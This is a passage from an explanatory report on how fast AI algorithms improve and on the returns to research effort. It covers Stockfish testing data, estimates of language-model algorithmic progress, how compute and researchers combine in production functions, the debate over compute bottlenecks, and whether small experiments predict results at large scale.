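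| Software | Measure of efficiency | Doubling time | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training compute | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Amount of practice needed | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Running time | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Running time | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

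Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

All four medians are above 1, but the data behind them are thin. The highest value, for SAT solvers, is based on a remark in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that remark with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. Computer vision improved more than twice as fast but has a much lower r, because its number of authors nearly doubled every year, while the number working on SAT solvers grew by less than 10% a year. Much of this difference could come from how they defined each field. For computer vision, they counted authors who worked on both computer vision and deep learning,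 a combination that was new in 2012, so the count started near zero and grew quickly.

Researchers may also be more likely to measure progress in fields that have made some. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a survey of algorithms across computer science, which found that close to half of algorithm families had seen essentially no efficiency gain on large problems over several decades. Nobody has estimated r for most of those families.

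### The Stockfish record

Stockfish is a free chess program far stronger than any human player. Contributors submit proposed improvements to Fishtest, a public testing system that plays the changed version against the current one on volunteers' computers. If the new version does well enough, the developers adopt the change. Fishtest logs every test, so research effort on Stockfish can be measured by the number of experiments rather than by headcount, the measure available in most fields.

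The developers also measure how much stronger each new version is in Elo points, the rating scale for chess players. A chess program plays better with more computing time, so a gain in rating is equivalent to some amount of extra computing. Erdil and colleagues used a conversion rate, recommended by a major contributor to Stockfish, at which 99 points equal a doubling of efficiency. A change that adds 2 points then counts as an efficiency gain of about 1.4%. They ended up with 255 measurements of A between 2013 and 2024, along with the number of tests completed each day.

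On average, the number of tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%. Dividing one rate by the other gives an r of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole history, they got:

- λ = 0.39 (standard error 0.08)
- β = 0.48 (standard error 0.07)
- r = 0.83 (standard error 0.15)

The simple ratio is almost three times too high because progress wasn't steady. With the fitted exponents, 23% more tests each year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. In the model, Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year because it still had many easy improvements left in 2013, and those gains inflate the ratio even though they didn't come from growth in testing. Estimates for other fields that rely on the simple ratio could have the same fault.

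A λ of 0.39 means that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%, and running ten times as many makes it about 2.5 times as fast. With β at 0.48, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 28% if the number of tests stays the same. To keep progress at the same pace, the developers need about 2.3 times as many tests for every doubling of efficiency.

This λ is low for a project that can stack its improvements, so the extra tests may have tried weaker ideas or near-duplicates of others. Alternatively, the supply of computers may have grown faster than the supply of people with good ideas for changes. The number of tests isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and it counts every test equally, however many games the test took.

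The evidence that testing drives progress is better here than in the US economy. A test of λ = 0 gave p = 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and checked it against the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as likely under the version in which tests matter as under the version in which they don't, which is a modest advantage.

The estimate of λ may also be biased because progress can affect the number of tests. If volunteers lend more computers when the project is going well, tests and progress will rise together even if the extra tests achieve little, and the estimate will be too high. If developers test more when progress stalls, the estimate will be too low. To separate cause from effect, Erdil and colleagues needed something that changed the number of tests for reasons unrelated to the engine's prospects, but they couldn't find anything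 suitable.

Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when it adopted NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions. Programmers of engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, had developed the method earlier. Fishtest recorded the tests used to adapt it to Stockfish, but not the shogi programmers' work in developing it.

Epoch AI gives its Stockfish estimate more weight than the other four because the data are much better. At least one difference should make experiments less productive in AI research than in Stockfish development. Fishtest tests changes to Stockfish in actual games of chess, while an AI developer usually has to judge a change to a large model by its effect on a small one.

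### How fast language-model methods improve

AI companies don't publish anything like the Fishtest log, so outsiders estimate how fast A grows for language models by comparing published models of different ages. They calculate how much less compute the newer models need to reach the same performance.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) produced the estimate that most later work starts from. It covered models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. This was faster than progress in other software, though increases in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study.

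Some newer estimates are close to that figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the cost of running open-weight models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and estimated a factor of about 3 a year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

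Other estimates are far higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) searched for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less training compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, though the paper calls this method quite unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published an estimate of about 60 times a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. This measures catch-up, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier because developers can copy what worked for others who have already reached that level.

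The figures also depend on assumptions that are hard to check. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the rate of algorithmic progress at severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warned that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It suggested that most of the gain might come from better training data. Some of the gains also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that ten years of progress that cut the compute needed for large training runs by a factor of thousands may have cut it by a factor of only about 20 for very small ones.

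Inputs grew quickly over the same years. Tadepalli cites growth of about 2.3 times a year in OpenAI's staff, and about 2.4 times a year for AI companies since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute for all purposes rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

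Tadepalli divides his pooled rate of progress by the growth in staff and gets an r of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. He also lists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's earlier estimate of 1.89 for language models. Most of the uncertainty comes from the measure of progress. With the same growth in staff, a rate of 10 times a year would give an r of 2.7, and MIRI's figure of 60 times a year would give 4.8.

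### What the history can't separate

Tadepalli's ratio counts researchers but not the compute for their experiments, which also grew. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use growth rates equivalent to about 3.7 times a year for compute, 2.3 for staff and 3 for methods. Dividing the growth of methods by the growth of staff alone gives an r of about 1.3. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight lowers r to just under 1. These growth rates aren't enough to determine the right weight, because almost any mixture of inputs fits when every input grows exponentially.

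Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster chips let researchers try more complex ideas. If so, some of the progress attributed to researchers in an estimate would not have happened without faster chips.

Ideas also come from outside whatever group a researcher counts. NNUE came to Stockfish from shogi, and AI companies use methods that universities and competitors have published. Counting only one company's staff leaves out this outside research, while counting everyone in the field includes many people whose work the company never uses. Bloom and colleagues had this problem with artificial light. Its price has fallen enormously, partly because of electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, but they dropped it from their study because they couldn't work out whose research to count.

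The estimate of r can change a good deal depending on whose research effort is counted. Suppose methods improve by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the relevant effort is OpenAI's staff, which grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, r is about 1.1. If it is a wider community that grows by half each year, r is about 2.3. To address this, Ho and Whitfill propose running experiments on the research process itself, for example by giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each team makes.

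### Why a high r can go with a small immediate gain

The effect in the first year after a company doubles its experiments depends on λ, which can't be determined from even a perfect estimate of r. An r of 2 is consistent with a λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.4, but also with a λ of 0.2 and a β of 0.1.

Two hypothetical companies each improve their methods threefold every year, and each doubles its research effort beyond its planned growth. At the first company, λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, so r is 2. At the second, both are 0.8, so r is 1. The table shows how much higher A is than it would have been without the doubling.

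| Time since the doubling | First company (r = 2) | Second company (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.17 times | 1.57 times |
| 5 years | 1.84 times | 1.99 times |
| 10 years | 2.57 times | 2.00 times |
| Very long run | 4 times | 2 times |

The first company has twice the returns to research, but it gains less for more than five years. Its progress speeds up by only 15% at first, compared with 74% at the second company. The first company's speedup lasts, though, because better methods make further improvements only slightly harder to find. If β is close to zero, as one estimate from a public training contest suggests, r can be enormous no matter how small λ is.

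The Stockfish record is useful because its test volume rose and fell enough to separate the two exponents. The resulting estimate is that doubling the number of experiments speeds up progress by 31%. Studies of whole economies also tend to find a λ well below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time.

Those estimates come from periods when effort grew gradually. Fishtest grew by an average of 23% a year, so developers had time to recruit contributors, improve their tools and build on each batch of results before starting the next. The formula assumes that λ would be the same if a company multiplied its experiments by a hundred within a month, but no historical series includes such a jump. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, the economist Phil Trammell argues that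 even millions of automated researchers could hit a ceiling set by how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

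## Estimates of how compute and researchers combine

The historical estimates mostly treat research effort as a single quantity. But when a new data centre opens, a developer can double its experiment compute within months without hiring anyone. The gain from the extra experiments depends on F, the function that combines compute and labour into research effort.

### Two production functions, one example

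If every experiment takes a researcher one day to write and the company's chips one day to run, and the two steps never overlap, each experiment takes two days. Doubling the compute cuts the run to half a day, so each experiment takes a day and a half and the team completes 1.33 times as many. Even with unlimited compute, each experiment would still take a day to write, so the team could complete at most twice as many as with the original compute.

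These numbers match Whitfill and Wu's formula for F, known as the CES function (short for constant elasticity of substitution). With equal weights and σ = 0.5, it reduces to

R = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

A researcher could also use compute to save her own time, for example by testing all four candidate settings instead of spending a morning working out which is most promising. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), this substitution is always possible, so adding compute can increase research effort without limit even if the number of researchers is fixed. With equal weights on compute and labor, multiplying compute by 10,000 multiplies research effort by 100.

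The compute elasticity is the percentage rise in effort from a 1% rise in compute. It starts at 0.5 both under Cobb-Douglas and with σ at 0.5. Under Cobb-Douglas it stays at 0.5 however much compute the team acquires, which is why people also call it the compute exponent. With σ at 0.5, it falls to 0.09 once compute has grown tenfold. Researchers therefore need to estimate both how much extra compute helps today and how quickly that benefit shrinks as compute grows relative to staff.

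With σ at 0.5 and a fixed supply of chips, adding researchers likewise cannot more than double the effort. Most of the debate about these functions concerns this case, because AI systems may soon provide enormous amounts of research labour while the supply of chips grows slowly.

### What spending shares suggest

A company gets the most research for its money when the last dollar spent on compute buys as much progress as the last dollar spent on salaries. At that point, compute's share of research spending equals the compute elasticity. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up 59% to 75% of a leading AI company's research spending, and settle on an elasticity of 0.67.

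This reasoning assumes the company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. If chips are rationed, an extra dollar of compute would be worth more than an extra dollar of salary, so compute's share of spending would understate the elasticity for compute.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied the same logic to much broader data and got an exponent of 0.2 on compute. In research and development organisations across the United States, pay makes up about 80% of value added (the value of an organisation's output minus what it buys from other firms). They assigned the remaining 20% to computing and tested the resulting Cobb-Douglas function against about five decades of history. They measured compute as the country's stock of computing hardware, in operations per second, and labour as the number of people in computing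 occupations.

Over that period computing resources doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. An exponent of 0.2 on compute produces this difference in growth rates if labour is held constant. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponent from payroll data and fitted only the overall level of the curve, so their method did not guarantee the match. But many other exponents would also fit fairly well, because both series rise smoothly for decades.

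The exponent also fits some measures of progress much worse than others. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of machine learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, far faster than the number of papers did. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing has risen, and that the national stock therefore understates the growth in compute for AI. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

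An elasticity of 0.2 is probably too low for a present-day AI developer. It reflects organisations that spend most of their money on people, and value added excludes rented computing, which can be an AI company's largest research expense. The same method gives an elasticity more than three times as high when the spending figures come from AI companies.

### Four AI companies and two answers

Economists estimate σ from how companies respond when relative prices change, because spending shares at a single moment give no information about it. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to a researcher's salary. If σ is 1, the company buys twice as much compute per researcher and its spending shares stay the same. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much per researcher, and compute's share of the budget rises. If σ is 0, it doesn't change the ratio of compute to researchers.

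Whitfill and Wu used this idea to produce the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Assuming that each company chose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wanted, they derived

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. σ is the slope of the line when the logarithm of compute per employee is plotted against the logarithm of relative prices. Each company has its own constant, in case some were more productive than others.

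The estimated slope is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if the relative price of compute halved. Compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and increasing either one alone could raise research output without limit.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they defined as

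E = x · (experiment compute) / (training compute)

The ratio is the number of full-size training runs that would fit in the experiment budget. The factor x accounts for extrapolation from smaller runs. For example, if a run a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Better methods don't raise E, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the full-size run in the same proportion.

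When E replaces compute, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without also adding near-frontier experiments.

The two answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. The price of a single arithmetic operation fell steeply, and companies bought far more computation per employee, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments, and compute took a growing share of their spending, as it would if compute and researchers were complements.

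Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

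They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, the estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so σ could easily be 1 or less. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, which makes the inputs weak complements instead of strong substitutes.

A more serious weakness in the data is that companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates of σ would still hold. But it may well have changed over a decade in which these companies grew from research labs into large businesses. Since E, the number of near-frontier experiments, is the ratio of experiment compute to training compute, the assumption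 also gives E the same value for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

It also means that training compute enters both sides of the second regression. That largely explains why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation, so the close fit is no reason to prefer it. Whitfill and Wu argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the first regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. This is a better reason to prefer the second regression, but it only shows that something is wrong with the first, and both could be wrong.

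Other inputs were also partly guesswork. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu simulated errors of the size they thought likely, the standard error of the second estimate grew to 0.42, so σ for near-frontier experiments could be anything up to about 0.7.

Adding more companies of the same kind might not help much. The DeepMind data alone give nearly the same estimates as the data from all four companies, because computing got cheaper, training runs got bigger and staff grew at all of them. A company may also have bought more compute because its researchers had learned to use it better, or because investors had more money to offer, and the regression would attribute some of that increase to the price. Using local wages to isolate changes in pay was an attempt to address this. Whitfill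 and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly.

### What researchers say they would lose

Another approach is to ask researchers how much faster or slower they would work with a different amount of compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. That corresponds to a compute exponent of 0.70.

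A small survey of AI researchers for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development published in 2025, points to a lower estimate. Ryan Greenblatt, whose exponents Tadepalli used, inferred an exponent of about 0.43 from the answers. At that value, a company that lost 90% of its experiment compute would make progress 2.7 times more slowly. Greenblatt himself guessed that losing 80% would slow a human research staff by a factor of about 2, after assuming an exponent of 0.5 and checking it against the survey. Tadepalli used 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour, which puts the compute exponent between Greenblatt's two values. None of these values comes from fitting a curve to research output.

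Greenblatt uses "labour" to mean how fast researchers work. Adding researchers helps less than speeding them up, because their work overlaps. If compute and labour both have exponents of 0.5, doubling either compute or every researcher's speed makes progress 41% faster, while doubling the number of researchers makes it only 19% faster. Compute matters more when AI systems do the research, since both the experiments and the researchers run on it. Greenblatt estimates that losing four fifths of the compute would then slow progress by a factor of about 3.5.

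*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) implies a higher range for the compute exponent, 0.52 to 0.88. Thomas Kwa built the model at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour accounts for 12% to 35% of the combined exponents and compute for the rest. Kwa based the labour range on other forecasting models and on asking around.

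The next table converts each exponent into the effect of ten times the compute with the same staff.

| Estimate | Basis | Compute exponent | Speed of progress with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | Payroll in US research organisations | 0.20 | 1.6 times |
| *AI 2027* survey | Researchers' guesses | 0.43 | 2.7 times |
| Greenblatt | Judgement, checked against the survey | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
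| Ho and Whitfill | Spending at AI companies | 0.67 | 4.7 times |
| Gemini researcher | One person's guess | 0.70 | 5.0 times |
| METR | Other models and informal enquiries | 0.52–0.88 | 3.3–7.6 times |

The entry for Ho and Whitfill assumes a parallelisation exponent (λ) of 1, because their 0.67 describes research effort, not the speed of progress. If λ were 0.5, the 4.7 would drop to 2.2. The researchers' guesses presumably already allow for overlap, since the researchers were thinking about how quickly their company would move.

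Every exponent in the table is below 1, so all of these estimates imply diminishing returns to extra compute without extra staff, though they differ on how quickly returns diminish. All of the guesses concern a fivefold or tenfold change, which a researcher can picture much more easily than a thousandfold one.

### Leaving labour out, or splitting it in two

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. A model of AI research might be able to leave out labour if compute is scarce enough. After a short adjustment period, the growth rate of A in the paper's model equals r times the growth rate of experiment compute.

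Whitfill and colleagues used the model to forecast METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the model, its growth is proportional to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows towards 2030, AI agents reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They call the scenario primarily illustrative.

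To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which differ in training compute but share their methods. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as the model requires. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test the assumption that research progress depends on compute alone. They justify that assumption only as plausible and convenient, and they acknowledge that it rules out any acceleration driven by AI researchers.

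In an appendix, they add human researchers through a Cobb-Douglas function. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They give labour an exponent of 0.67 and cite Ho and Whitfill, who assigned that figure to compute. With the exponents corrected, the reduction is a few percentage points closer to 50%. The compute-only version is therefore a reasonable approximation as long as staff numbers grow slowly and compute has the larger exponent. It could be badly wrong if AI systems multiplied the research labour a hundredfold.

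The opposite approach is to describe labour in more detail. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, separates two kinds of research work in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Coding labour turns ideas into working experiments. Research taste is the judgement used to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* had already made this distinction by defining a "superhuman coder" as a system that implements experiments but needn't come up with them or decide which to run first.

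The model combines the inputs in two steps:

experiment throughput = F(coding labour, experiment compute)

research effort = research taste · experiment throughput

The model calculates throughput from coding labour and experiment compute using a CES function. The elasticity of substitution (σ) is about 0.87, so the two inputs are mild complements. Before combining them, the model applies diminishing returns to each, by default raising coding labour to the power 0.5 and experiment compute to the power 0.65. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports only minor changes to the model since then.

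Because σ is below 1, unlimited coding labour can speed up research only to a certain point. AI Futures Project gave a 90% range of 2 to about 200 times for that limit. As coding labour becomes more abundant, AI Futures Project expects further gains from it to matter less, because the supply of experiment compute limits research. Taste has no such ceiling, since it multiplies whatever throughput the company has. In the default settings, researchers in the top thousandth for taste get 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments as the median researcher.

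An experiment count measures throughput but not taste. Under this model, a company that doubled its experiments by letting AI agents with half the taste of its staff choose them would make no more progress than before. The extra detail requires more guesses, and the project says that data support only some of the parameters and the rest are based on intuition.

### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

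The dispute is about what happens when AI systems do the research and each advance speeds up the next. Writers at Epoch AI expect a shortage of compute to stop the acceleration early. They note that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, but that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. For example, they cite a 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argue that at that value the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient.

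Whitfill and Wu derived demanding conditions for progress to keep accelerating while compute is fixed. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve (a difficulty exponent β below 0), which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the old condition that r, the returns to research, must be above 1 still applies. If σ is exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, r times the weight on labour must be above 1. With the compute elasticity of 0.67, labour's weight is a third, so r would have to be above 3. Ho and Whitfill point out that all of their own estimates fall short of this condition.

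Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued against a tight bottleneck in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first calculated the fastest progress possible under different values of σ. The table uses equal weights and holds compute at its present level.

| σ | Highest possible speed of progress with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
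| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 (close to the manufacturing estimate) | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson finds the upper rows hard to believe, because unlimited, superhumanly capable researchers could design far better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise all the code the company runs. He thinks a limit below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which leaves σ between about 0.83 and 1. An earlier survey of eight AI researchers supports part of this, with a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the company's best. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* draws partly on such surveys to estimate that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast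 as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

This is fairly weak evidence because it consists of people's impressions of a situation nobody has experienced. Davidson's speeds also assume that λ is 1. With the λ of 0.39 from the Stockfish record, the limit of 32 on research effort would limit the speed of progress to about 4. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit, and says this position deserves more exploration.

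His criticism of borrowing σ from manufacturing is stronger. Those estimates come from factories where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while in the scenario it changes by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of workers who think faster or better. They also tend to cover short periods, and longer studies find higher values. Jones has suggested that this is because a business that suddenly has plenty of labour can't use it well at first, but in time finds production methods that suit the new mix. An AI company full of fast-working AI researchers might reorganise within weeks.

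Davidson also argues that researchers can switch between several routes to better AI. If a shortage of large-scale experiments limited progress, a company could focus on work that needs fewer of them, such as better tools for existing models. This differs from a CES function with a low σ, in which the scarcer of the two inputs limits output.

Even so, he doesn't dismiss the bottleneck. For σ between 0.83 and 1, the exact value matters little until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude, after which it matters a great deal. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Kwa chose Cobb-Douglas for METR on similar grounds. In his simulations, the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100, so a distant ceiling hardly affects the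 results.

Greenblatt goes further than Davidson and argues that recent history contradicts a low σ. He estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that made neural networks popular. Research labour grew by three or four orders of magnitude, or less after allowing for overlapping work. The ratio of compute to labour therefore rose by a factor of at least 10,000.

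The manufacturing estimate of σ, about 0.7, has implications for AI research that seem wrong. Suppose compute and labour had equal elasticities in 2012. A ten-thousandfold rise in compute relative to labour would then have reduced the compute elasticity to about 2%. Doubling a company's compute today would raise its research effort by only 1.5%, and companies would hardly be spending billions on it. If the elasticities are instead equal today, then labour's was about 2% in 2012, and doubling the number of researchers then would have achieved almost nothing. A low σ also implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but that share has grown.

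Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 rests on this last observation too, and both have the same weakness, which is that they apply to raw compute. Davidson accepts Greenblatt's argument against the simple model, and says it pushed him further towards a σ above 0.83. But he replies that the argument is much weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which he defines as those using 1% as much compute as the largest training run. That number hasn't grown by eight orders of magnitude. He guesses that it has fallen slightly, because companies enlarged their biggest training runs faster than their total supply of compute.

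After allowing for overlap, labour may have grown only tenfold over the same decade. With σ still at about 0.7, that would have reduced labour's elasticity from 50% to about 28%. Near-frontier experiments would have become the tighter constraint, but hiring would still be worthwhile, which roughly matches the state of the industry. The reply also explains why spending on compute is rising, since near-frontier experiments keep getting more expensive.

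However, in the original article Davidson had used nearly the same history to argue against the importance of near-frontier experiments. If they were a bottleneck, he reasoned, algorithmic progress would have slowed as the world's capacity to run them fell, and it hadn't. The two positions are compatible only if the decline was modest or if other inputs made up for it. The available figures are too rough to settle this. Denain and Wu's estimates for 2024 imply that OpenAI had about nine times as much R&D compute outside its final training runs as in them. If all of it had gone to experiments, it would have been enough for about 900 experiments, each using 1% of the compute of that year's final runs combined. No comparable estimate exists for 2015.

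Greenblatt also has a thought experiment that applies to both versions, about a company with OpenAI's chips whose employees think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He expects this company to be perhaps ten times slower than OpenAI. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if making researchers faster or better stopped helping right at the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson calls this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. A defender of that version could answer that the slow company would have more compute than it could use, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more, so real companies are already closer to being constrained by compute.

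Greenblatt suggests a function that would allow for a compute bottleneck and still be consistent with past progress, in which more compute always speeds up progress but the gain from adding labour eventually levels off, perhaps because an experiment can only be designed so well. A CES function can't represent this because it treats compute and labour symmetrically. If a developer runs more experiments without adding researchers, a low σ in a CES function implies that the extra experiments soon become useless, while under Greenblatt's function they keep helping.

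Time may be a separate constraint. Ho and Whitfill observe that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to come before others. They describe a model by Phil Trammell in which the gain from extra research effort depends on the level methods have already reached, so a sudden jump in effort can't produce an equally sudden jump in A. Twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments at once, but won't necessarily shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

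The disagreement about near-frontier experiments depends mainly on how small an informative experiment can be. Whitfill and Wu's second model represents this with the factor x. The size of x does not affect their estimate of σ as long as x is constant. But if better researchers, human or artificial, learn to draw reliable conclusions from ever smaller runs, x rises and skilled labour can replace near-frontier compute.

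## Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

With the compute needed to train one language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), a developer could instead train 1,024 models with 34 million parameters or 65,536 with 4 million. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives these ratios from the usual practice of increasing training data in proportion to model size, so that doubling a model's size quadruples the compute needed to train it. The small runs are a worthwhile choice only if their results also hold for large models.

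### Two kinds of improvement

A language model's loss is its error in predicting text. Some of it is irreducible, because nothing can predict the next word perfectly, and the rest falls as training compute C grows. The usual formula for this decline, known as a scaling law, is

loss − irreducible loss = a · C^(−s)

where a larger s means a steeper fall. Suppose a developer's current method has an s of 0.10, and count compute in multiples of one small test run. A scale-independent improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale, say 20%. With a scale-dependent improvement, the share changes with scale. In this example it raises s to 0.11 but leaves the loss in the small test exactly where it was. To match a run of the current method with compute C, it needs C^(0.10/0.11).

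| Compute of the run to be matched (small test = 1) | Saved by the scale-independent change | Saved by the scale-dependent change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 72% |

A team that runs only the small test adopts the change that saves 20% and throws away the one that would have saved 72%.

The team could look for a steeper curve by repeating the comparison at ten times the compute, where the scale-dependent change lowers the reducible part of the loss by 2.3%. Predicting the change's effect at full scale is harder. If the team mismeasures the ratio between the losses at the two sizes by 1%, it will predict that the change makes the largest run 2.1 or 5.6 times as efficient, when the true factor is 3.5.

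An idea can also help at small scale and hurt at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study of data filtering, which removes low-quality text before training. Filtering helped when compute was small, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

### How much past progress depended on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to work out which changes had made language models more efficient. They started with a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, but with only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

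Most changes had little effect. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range) earlier in each layer. The AdamW optimizer gave a gain of 1.67 over an older one, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, made a difference of less than 5%.

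The gains also overlapped. Undoing four of the newer changes together removed a gain of only 1.33x, although their separately measured gains multiply to 3.55x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably do worse than in a Model T.

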